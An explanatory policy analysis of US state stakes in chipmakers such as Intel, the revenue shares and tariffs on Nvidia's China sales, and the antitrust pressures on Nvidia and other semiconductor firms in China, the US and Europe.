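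A warrant is a right to buy new shares at a fixed price. At Intel's closing price of $57.40 on 27 November 2026, the government could use its warrants to buy $13.8 billion of shares for $4.8 billion. Most of that $9 billion gain would come at the expense of Intel's other shareholders, so they have a strong reason to oppose selling the foundry.

The government has no seat on Intel's board (SiliconANGLE, *Trump says US government will take 10% stake in Intel*, 2025). The limits on how it votes its shares don't apply to proposals that would break the agreement or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. That exception could be broad, because the government has a large say in what harms the relationship. Since August 2026 it has been allowed to sell its shares, but only through offerings in which banks spread them among many investors.

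The deal gave the government a share of Intel's value but also removed many of the conditions on the grants. Intel's filing on the closing shows that the company no longer has to reach construction milestones to be paid or share project cash flow above set thresholds, though it still cannot expand chipmaking in certain foreign countries. Without the milestones, the government has less power to make Intel build.

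### The shareholder lawsuit

Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is suing the board and the Commerce Department in a case that has been before the federal court in Delaware since April 2026 (Justia, *Paisner v. Tan et al*, 2026). *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes notes of a call in which David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, told Intel's finance chief not to treat the offer as a negotiation. Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse but warned of consequences he could not predict. The directors found the proposed terms unattractive but approved the deal two days later.

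Paisner calls this extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate payment of the grants. The Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement. A hearing is set for 10 December 2026.

Taylor-Kale (2026) points out in *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground* that Congress has given only a few agencies the power to hold equity. Taylor-Kale, a former Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, supports government stakes in principle but wants Congress to set rules for them. The timing is probably the weakest part of the government's case, because it asked for shares after signing the award. It may have been free to ask for them when it first offered the grants.

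### More stakes in chip companies

The government's Intel shares were worth about $61 billion at their peak in June 2026 and $24 billion in early November (Phillips, 2026, *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*). Even the lower figure, which includes the shares in escrow, is nearly three times what the government paid.

Other deals have followed. By July 2026 the administration had announced $26.7 billion of investments in 30 deals, 17 of them by the Commerce Department, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio*. In December 2025 the department moved to take a $150 million stake in xLight, which is developing a new kind of light source for EUV lithography. In July 2026 it signed letters of intent to give seven companies $874 million in return for minority stakes, including up to $300 million for the foundry GlobalFoundries (Nazzaro,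 2026). Some of the deals are not final, and Fortune (2026) found that agencies report their stakes in different ways, which makes the whole portfolio hard to follow.

### What the stake does for packaging

Intel can package AI accelerators in New Mexico, including ones with dies from other foundries, so it could in principle supply the packaging step that TSMC's Arizona factory lacks. But the government's stake added little to that ability. About $500 million of the original CHIPS Act award was for New Mexico, and Intel would have received it without the stake. The law does not let Intel spend the grants on its packaging plant in Malaysia. The warrants do little to keep Intel from selling a packaging plant, since it could probably do so and still own more than 51 per cent of its foundry business.

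Intel's main difficulty is finding customers, who would have to redesign and retest their packages. Shapiro suggested that the administration's goodwill could help Intel attract them. A month after the deal, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel and to develop products with it, though Jensen Huang said the administration had played no part. The investment did not commit Nvidia to move its accelerators from TSMC's packaging lines to Intel's.

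### From 15 to 25 per cent

Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from AI chips sold in China as a condition of their export licences. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said similar agreements could follow in other industries.

Nvidia may never have paid the US government its 15% share of H20 sales. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified under oath on 2 December 2026, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026). He had told the administration that the company would not pay because he saw no legal basis for it, according to News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026). The amount was small in any case, at $7.5 million on the $50 million of H20s Nvidia sold in the quarter to October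 2025.

President Trump first wanted half of Nvidia's H200 sales to China. Huang told lawmakers that he had suggested 15 per cent and accepted 25, as Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. This time the government used a tariff to collect its share. The proclamation of 14 January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), imposes a 25 per cent duty on certain advanced chips. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, public bodies and most other domestic uses.

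Licensed H200s incur the duty when they enter the United States for testing. Importers can often get a duty refunded when they re-export the goods, but the proclamation bars that refund here. The government therefore keeps the money even if Beijing never releases the chips from storage in Hong Kong.

This arrangement may have a gap, because the duty applies when goods are "entered for consumption", a customs term for formal entry into the American market. Unless the licence requires formal entry, an exporter might owe no duty on chips that it tests in a foreign trade zone, an area treated as outside customs territory, and then sends to China.

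### One sale in dollars

Suppose Nvidia sells an H200 to a Chinese company for $30,000. The last column shows what is left before Nvidia's own costs.

| Arrangement | Government receives | Nvidia keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent of revenue | $4,500 | $25,500 |
| 25 per cent duty, import value $30,000 | $7,500 | $22,500 |
| 25 per cent duty, import value $10,000 | $2,500 | $27,500 |

The last row matters because customs normally values goods at the price the importer paid. If Nvidia bought the finished chip from its suppliers for $10,000 and imported it at that value, the duty would be only about 8 per cent of the final price. Customs declarations are confidential, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

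Nvidia could also pass the duty on to the buyer. Chinese companies are paying about three times last year's price for H200 servers, so many would probably accept another $7,500 per chip.

If the duty took a full 25% of the price, the US government would have collected $600 million on Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 2026. It would collect about $4.4 billion on the roughly 580,000 H200s that BIS has licensed, if they sold for $30,000 each.

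### Is it a tax on exports?

The US Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a port charge on exports because the charge depended on the value of the cargo rather than the cost of the port's services. A 15 per cent share of revenue has the same defect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR, also forbids charging a fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application.

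The administration never published a full legal defence of the 15 per cent share. In August 2025 the White House said the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details. A defence that the companies had agreed to pay voluntarily would be hard to accept if payment was the condition for a licence.

The tariff is easier to defend. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, and the president argued in the proclamation that the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips. But *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, by the law firm White & Case, says the duty applies to chips not intended for use in the United States. Taxing chips that are about to be re-exported does little to reduce American dependence on imports, and in practice works much like an export tax.

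The government could reply that it charges the duty on entry, and that a Taiwanese chip passing through an American laboratory is not an article "exported from any State" in the constitutional sense. A court's answer would depend on whether it looked at the form of the duty or its effect. Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* mentions the Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs, but those tariffs rested on a different law.

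No court is known to have ruled on either the 15 per cent share or this use of the tariff. Nvidia and AMD are best placed to sue, but they need licences from the US government. Huang called the demand unusual but said Nvidia would comply with a properly enacted rule that applied to the whole industry, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026).

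### Did the money change a licensing decision?

Huang's testimony is the strongest evidence that it did, because it shows the president negotiating a price for permission to export a chip for which BIS had until then presumed it would refuse licenses. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said it showed how far the administration had put national security "up for sale".

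But the testimony does not show that Trump would have refused the licences without the payment. Officials had promised Nvidia licences for the H20 in July 2025, a month before the 15 per cent share became public. The administration has also kept Blackwell chips off the Chinese market, although Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia would pay the same 25 per cent on them. A government interested mainly in revenue would have wanted to license them. Even $600 million a quarter is less than 0.1 per cent of federal revenue, though a president may value the payment as proof of a good bargain.

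The money probably influenced the conditions, especially the requirement to test the chips in the United States. An American laboratory could presumably test them in Taiwan, but then the government could not collect its tariff. BIS might answer that it can supervise a laboratory more easily in the United States.

There is no public evidence that the Intel stake has affected a licence. The potential conflict is still serious, because a 1 per cent change in Intel's share price changes the value of the department's holding by about $250 million. In November 2026 BIS's foundry rule halted some Chinese designers' orders at TSMC and Samsung, Intel's main foundry rivals. Intel had little to gain, since it would face the same presumption if those designers placed their orders with it. A broad chip tariff could help Intel more. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said one is coming, with exemptions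 for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

Intel also sells processors in China, and an official who restricted those sales would reduce the value of the department's Intel shares. The conflict of interest would be much greater with Nvidia if the government owned shares in it. Trump said in December 2026 that he had thought about taking a stake in the company, which would let the government profit from each licensed sale through both the tariff and the share price.

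The payments also make it harder to persuade allies. Washington is asking the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales of chipmaking tools for the sake of security while it collects money from American sales of AI chips.

### State ownership in Japan and China

Japan's government has bought whole companies through Japan Investment Corporation, a state-backed fund. In 2024 the fund acquired JSR, one of the largest makers of photoresist, for about 900 billion yen ($6 billion). The next year it led a group with Dai Nippon Printing and Mitsui Chemicals that bought Shinko Electric, which makes the substrates under advanced processors, for about 700 billion yen. The fund wanted JSR to invest and merge with competitors without pressure from the stock market. Ownership also lets it prevent foreign buyers from acquiring either company.

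Both purchases started later than planned because the fund was waiting for foreign competition authorities, including China's, to approve them. China's regulators could delay the deals because the companies do business in China, even though the buyer and its targets were Japanese.

China's Big Fund, which paid for most of Tongfu's purchase of AMD's plants, is larger and invests in far more companies. It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47 billion) in 2024. Much of this went into new factories, including SMIC's and YMTC's. Local governments often invest alongside the fund. It has paid for capacity that private investors would probably have found too risky, but it has also attracted corruption. Investigators detained several of its senior managers in 2022.

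### What an owner can and cannot do

CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that state shareholdings deter foreign takeovers, stabilize a company's finances and attract private investors. Export rules do none of this directly. How much an owner can do depends on the size of its stake and how it uses the money.

| Aim | Export rule | State ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Build new capacity | no | yes, if the state pays for new plants |
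| Block a sale of the company | no, though it can restrict technology transfers to the buyer | yes with a majority; Intel's warrants only make a sale costlier |
| Choose which customers get supply | only by forbidding some | yes with a majority; not with 9.9 per cent of Intel |
| Stop a foreign competitor from selling to China | sometimes, through American technology | no |
| Get goods out of a plant abroad | no | not if the local government blocks them |

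A government can do some of this without owning anything. The United States can block a foreign takeover on security grounds, and under the Defense Production Act it can order a company to fill defence contracts first.

State investment has its clearest advantage in building capacity, but the Japanese and American deals made little use of that advantage. Japan Investment Corporation bought existing shares, so its money went to JSR's and Shinko's former shareholders rather than into factories. The Commerce Department gave Intel money that the government had already promised and dropped the construction milestones. The Big Fund has paid directly for new plants, but SMIC still could not buy an EUV machine.

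## Antitrust cases against Nvidia and the question of monopoly

Governments can also use competition law to put pressure on chip companies. When Nvidia bought the Israeli company Mellanox in 2020, China's competition authority made it promise to keep supplying Chinese customers, but American export rules have forbidden part of that supply since 2022. The United States and France are also investigating whether Nvidia abuses its market power. These investigations may concern supporters of export controls, because a market with one dominant seller looks easier to control than one with several.

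### What Nvidia promised in order to buy Mellanox

Mellanox made networking equipment that lets thousands of processors work on one task. Nvidia paid about $6.9 billion for the company, and China's approval was the last major clearance the deal needed. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) worried that the merger could restrict competition in accelerators and in the equipment that connects them, according to Xinhua's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025). A company that sells both could, for example, make its network run badly with a rival's processors.

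SAMR approved Nvidia's Mellanox deal on seven conditions, two of them confidential. The five public ones cover bundling, supply, interoperability, open-source software and the protection of information, according to EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia’s Mellanox Deal*. Nvidia had to keep supplying Chinese customers on non-discriminatory terms and keep its products compatible with competitors' equipment.

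In December 2024, days after BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, SAMR began investigating whether Nvidia had kept these promises. It announced a preliminary finding of violations on 15 September 2025, while American and Chinese officials held trade talks in Madrid. MLex's *China announces escalation of Nvidia probe during US trade talks in Spain* (2025) points out that SAMR had previously called the violations "suspected" and now treated them as established.

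SAMR's notice was very short, and the fullest public account of its reasoning comes from Nvidia, the company it accused. In August 2026, Nvidia told investors that SAMR objected to the company's compliance with American export controls, which had required it to offer "degraded products" in China. Nvidia said SAMR considered this unfair discrimination against Chinese customers.

After the trade truce of late 2025, the White House said China would end its antitrust investigations of American chip companies. A year later SAMR had still not announced a final finding. Since April 2026 Nvidia has been able to apply to have the conditions lifted, but they bind the company until SAMR removes them, according to *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026). Beijing can therefore revive the case whenever it wants leverage in negotiations.

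A fine would be small relative to Nvidia's cash flow. Caixin Global (2025) gives the maximum as 10 per cent of the previous year's revenue, and cites the Qualcomm case of 2015, in which SAMR's predecessor based the fine on sales in China. Nvidia's Chinese sales were about $17 billion in the year to January 2025, so the maximum on that basis would be about $1.7 billion. Nvidia's operations brought in that much cash about every four days in the first half of its 2027 financial year. Nvidia also mentions possible orders about its networking business. These could do more damage than a fine, because its largest systems depend on Mellanox's technology.

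### Two governments, two sets of duties

Suppose an American and a Chinese company order H200s in the same week, and Nvidia has enough for only one of them. Under BIS's January 2026 licensing rule, Nvidia must certify that the Chinese order will not delay the American one. If it serves the American company first for that reason, SAMR can call this discrimination. *NVIDIA’s agreement with a Chinese regulator reportedly ran deeper than Huang’s testimony* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Huang repeatedly told Congress the United States should have "first and most" access to Nvidia's chips. That policy is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's 2020 promise.

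Pricing could cause the same trouble if Nvidia passed any of the 25 per cent American tariff on to its Chinese customers, who would then pay more than others for the same chip. Nvidia says it has been unable to do so. Leaving China would not help either, because Nvidia promised to keep supplying the country.

Beijing weakens its case by keeping out licensed H200s, which makes it harder to complain that Chinese companies get only inferior chips. But SAMR could answer that the violation began in 2022, years before Beijing restricted these imports.

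In December 2026, John Moolenaar said Nvidia's general counsel had told his committee that the company had also agreed not to move certain critical technology to the United States. Moolenaar did not identify the technology or say whether the agreement still holds, and Reuters could not establish whether it was one of the secret conditions. The agreement could matter for export controls because technology that engineers develop and keep in Israel may fall outside the EAR unless it draws on enough American technology.

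### Merger review as leverage

China can review a merger between two foreign companies if both sell enough there. It can often stop a deal without prohibiting it, by delaying approval past the deadline in the merger agreement. Qualcomm gave up its $44 billion purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP in 2018 after waiting almost two years for China's approval, and Intel abandoned its purchase of the Israeli foundry Tower in 2023 for the same reason.

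China's review of Synopsys's purchase of Ansys shows how closely such reviews can follow export policy. Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, agreed in January 2024 to buy Ansys, which makes engineering software, for $35 billion. By the middle of 2025 the deal needed only China's approval. On 29 May BIS sent Synopsys a letter restricting its sales there. Investors feared that SAMR would block the merger in retaliation, according to DealStreetAsia's *China gives conditional nod to Synopsys-Ansys deal, removing last major hurdle*. BIS withdrew the restrictions on 2 July (Synopsys, 2025), and SAMR approved the deal 12 days later.

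The timing suggests a trade, but SAMR also had ordinary reasons for some of its demands. It made Synopsys sell its optical simulation business and made Ansys sell a tool for analysing power consumption, much as American regulators had already done. The other conditions look more like protection against export controls. For ten years the merged company must honour all existing customer contracts and not bundle its products, according to MLex's *Synopsys-Ansys merger approved by China's SAMR with conditions* (2025). If BIS sends another letter like the one of 29 May, Synopsys will be in the same position as Nvidia.

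Slaughter and May's *蛇年回顾* (2026), a law firm's review of Chinese antitrust enforcement, finds that SAMR, China's antitrust regulator, attached conditions to clearly more mergers in 2025 and aimed them mainly at keeping supplies flowing to China. Companies also face a growing risk that SAMR will call in deals too small to require notification. This power lets SAMR review an American company's mergers even when export controls have reduced its sales in China, which are the ordinary basis for a review. That matters for Nvidia, whose licensed H200 sales to China made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026.

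### The American and European inquiries

| Authority | Subject | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and possible pressure on buyers | investigation since the Biden administration, no known charges |
| US Justice Department | technology licence from the chip start-up Groq | examining whether Nvidia avoided a merger review |
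| US Justice Department | purchase of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | asking questions; Nvidia expects to complete the deal in early to mid-2027 |
| France | Nvidia's market power, including developers' dependence on CUDA | "nearing the end" in July 2026, no known decision |
| EU, UK and South Korea | chip sales, allocation of supply, investments in AI companies | requests for information |
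| China | promises made in the Mellanox deal | preliminary finding of a violation |

The Groq case is about the structure of a December 2025 deal, in which Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's chip technology and hired its founder and other executives without buying the company. Kitson (2026), in *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*, puts the value at $17 billion, while other reports say $20 billion. A purchase of that size would have required notice to the government and a waiting period. Reuters expected a fine at most, according to 央视's *英伟达被查* (2026), a Chinese television report. American law sets the fine for failing to report a merger at a little over $50,000 a day, or about $19 million for a full year. That is roughly 0.1 per cent of the deal's value, which is too little to deter companies.

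Nvidia's deal for Hugging Face would give it a site where developers share open models. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, says officials are asking whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt rivals. One way would presumably be to make models run best on its own chips. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open.

LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reports that Nvidia's financial support for smaller cloud companies could expose it to an antitrust suit. Nvidia has agreed to buy computing capacity that some of these companies fail to sell. A cloud company with such a guarantee takes less risk in buying Nvidia's chips than AMD's, even if AMD's are cheaper. But the guarantees may also allow small companies to compete with Amazon and Microsoft, which need no help to borrow.

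*France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that French investigators raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023 and that France's competition authority warned the following year about the AI industry's dependence on CUDA. Nvidia says the authority is also questioning whether gaming chips and data-centre chips are separate products. This could affect export controls, because entry 3A090 exempts many gaming chips on the basis that Nvidia neither designs nor markets them for data centres. Nvidia's software licence has long restricted their use there. If France made Nvidia drop that restriction, BIS might conclude that the exemption no longer fits.

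TSMC has had less trouble with competition authorities than Nvidia. The European Commission asked it for information in 2017 about alleged anticompetitive practices but brought no charges. The American trade case that Republican lawmakers were pressing in June 2026 concerns patents on advanced chips (Hsiao, 2026, *US lawmakers push ITC to enforce patent case involving TSMC*). No competition authority appears to have opened a case over how TSMC allocates its CoWoS packaging.

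### Do export controls need a monopoly?

The argument that export controls benefit from Nvidia's dominance is that a government can watch one company more easily than ten, and that a buyer refused by a monopolist has nowhere else to go. On this view, an antitrust case that ended that dominance would damage a security policy.

A Chinese buyer cannot avoid export controls by switching suppliers as long as every supplier obeys the same rules. When BIS restricted chip-design software in May 2025, three competing companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, all cut off their Chinese customers. They could resume sales when BIS reversed the decision five weeks later. Similarly, the accelerator thresholds in 3A090 apply to AMD's chips as much as to Nvidia's. If Nvidia lost half its market to four American rivals, none of the five companies could sell the restricted chips to a Chinese buyer.

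ASML is a counterexample. It has a monopoly in EUV lithography, yet the US government has spent years arguing with the Dutch government over ASML's older machines, while it could bind three competing American toolmakers with a single rule. In memory, a stronger Micron, which is American, would not weaken the controls, but every usable stack made by CXMT, which is Chinese, does. For the controls, the nationality of a new supplier matters far more than the number of suppliers.

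More sellers would be harder to monitor. BIS would have to check more product lines against its thresholds, and more companies would have a reason to design chips just below them. A struggling start-up might also be more tempted than Nvidia to overlook a suspicious order. But the added difficulty is probably modest, because nearly all the American designers use TSMC, where the foundry rule already applies. Most of the alleged smuggling has also gone through server makers and resellers, and there are many of these regardless of Nvidia's market share.

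Competition might also lower prices outside China, which would slightly raise smugglers' profits. If the price of a Blackwell server fell from $500,000 to $400,000 and smugglers could still sell it in China for $2.8 million, their margin would rise from $2.3 million to $2.4 million, or about 4 per cent.

Some antitrust remedies could undermine the export controls. If an authority ordered Nvidia to let any competitor's chips run CUDA programs, AMD would gain, but so would Huawei, because Nvidia's customers could switch to its chips without rewriting their software. The authority could limit the order to companies that may lawfully receive the technology, but published specifications would be hard to keep from anyone else. Banning Nvidia from pressuring customers, or blocking it from buying Hugging Face, would not carry this risk.

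Export controls can create competitors by keeping foreign companies out of the Chinese market. Nvidia says its exclusion has helped rivals build larger groups of developers and customers "to challenge us worldwide". Huang argued for selling to China on the same grounds, but Huawei can't yet meet demand at home, let alone take Nvidia's customers elsewhere.

Beijing, like Washington, protects Huawei from competition with Nvidia. Nvidia reports that Beijing has endorsed efficiency standards for data centres that could shut out some of its products. If the United States lifted every control, Beijing could keep much of this protection in place while Huawei regained its foreign suppliers.

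### Dividing up scarce packaging and memory

Export rules bar some buyers but place almost no limits on how suppliers divide their output among lawful ones. How TSMC splits its packaging lines between Nvidia and AMD, or whether SK Hynix serves Google before a start-up, depends on contracts and money.

| Law | What it can do about reserved capacity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Export rules | exclude some buyers; make exporters protect American orders when selling to China | no ranking of lawful buyers |
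| Antitrust law | stop a dominant company from reserving capacity to shut out rivals | slow, and hard to prove |
| Defense Production Act | put defence orders first; allocate goods in an emergency | cannot compel a factory abroad |
| US-first proposals | give American buyers a chance to buy before Chinese ones | no help to a small American buyer against a large one |

Buying a large share of a supplier's output is not in itself illegal. American courts seldom rule against an exclusive contract that covers less than 30 or 40 per cent of a market. Nvidia's expected share of CoWoS-type packaging is well above that, but that share comes from its own purchases, and TSMC remains free to sell the rest to others. A rival would have a much stronger case if Nvidia reserved capacity it did not need. If 100,000 of its roughly 595,000 wafers for 2026 went unused, the unused capacity would nearly equal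 AMD's whole allocation. Regulators in several countries have asked Nvidia about its "efforts to allocate supply", so they may already have figures on how much of its reserved capacity it uses.

Even a successful case would come too late for the companies that lacked chips, because antitrust cases can last much longer than the roughly one year between new generations of Nvidia accelerators. In 2009 the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion over rebates that allegedly kept computer makers from buying AMD's processors. Intel fought the fine until 2024, when it won.

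The Defense Production Act works faster. The Pentagon can mark a contract as a priority order, which an American supplier must accept and deliver before its ordinary orders. The supplier passes the priority on to its own American suppliers. BIS, which administers the chip export controls, also runs this system for industrial goods, so it could help decide which American buyers get chips first. The act also lets the government allocate scarce goods more broadly, with stricter conditions for civilian markets.

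Washington could probably order Nvidia to deliver finished accelerators to the Pentagon first, but it could not order TSMC's plants in Taiwan to package more of them. The act already covers Intel's packaging plant in New Mexico, and it will be more useful when Amkor's plant in Arizona opens.

The GAIN AI Act would have required chip companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final version. BIS then included a milder version in its January 2026 licensing rule. Neither version helps an American university that Microsoft has outbid. Chinese buyers take so few licensed chips that putting Americans ahead of them frees little supply, and American companies compete more with one another for chips than with Chinese buyers.

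### When a joint refusal to sell is a cartel

A company can generally choose its customers, so TSMC may refuse advanced packaging to Chinese designers even where no export rule requires it, as long as it decides alone. If TSMC, Samsung and Intel agreed to refuse the same customers, they would be organising a boycott, which competition law treats much like price-fixing. Good intentions would be unlikely to protect them. In 1990 the US Supreme Court condemned a joint refusal by lawyers in Washington to take court-appointed cases at low pay, although the lawyers argued that better pay would serve poor defendants.

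The memory makers have particular reason to be careful. Samsung and Hynix pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices and paid fines of $300 million and $185 million, while Micron avoided a fine by cooperating. If the three met today and agreed to stop selling HBM to China, the agreement would also leave more memory for customers elsewhere, and an investigator would want to know what else they had discussed.

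American antitrust law might not apply if only Chinese buyers were harmed, because a 1982 statute excludes most export conduct that does no harm inside the United States. Chinese law would apply, because it covers agreements made abroad that restrict competition in China, and it specifically forbids joint boycotts.

Companies that stop selling because a government orders them to have no need to agree among themselves. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron stopped selling HBM to China after December 2024 because BIS required each of them to get a licence, and obeying the same rule is not a conspiracy. American courts have accepted compliance with a government order as a defence even when the government was foreign. In 1970 a federal court in Delaware rejected a refiner's boycott claim against oil companies that had refused to sell it Venezuelan crude, because Venezuela had forbidden the sales.

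The protection is weaker when officials only encourage companies to hold back, and it may not cover companies that agree among themselves to go beyond an order. TSMC and Samsung could catch more front companies like those that may have hidden behind Sophgo's orders if they shared information about suspicious customers, but a shared blacklist could look like a boycott. They can reduce that risk by reporting separately to BIS and letting it issue the warning. The Defense Production Act also lets companies coordinate on a government-sponsored plan if the attorney general finds that no less anticompetitive method would work.

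None of this binds a foreign court or regulator. American judges have sometimes deferred to Chinese law. In 2021 an appeals court threw out a judgment of about $148 million against Chinese vitamin C producers because Chinese law had required them to coordinate prices. SAMR's preliminary finding against Nvidia suggests that it will not readily defer to American law in the same way. Samsung and SK Hynix, which own large memory factories in China, would have more to lose than Micron if SAMR applied the same reasoning to HBM.
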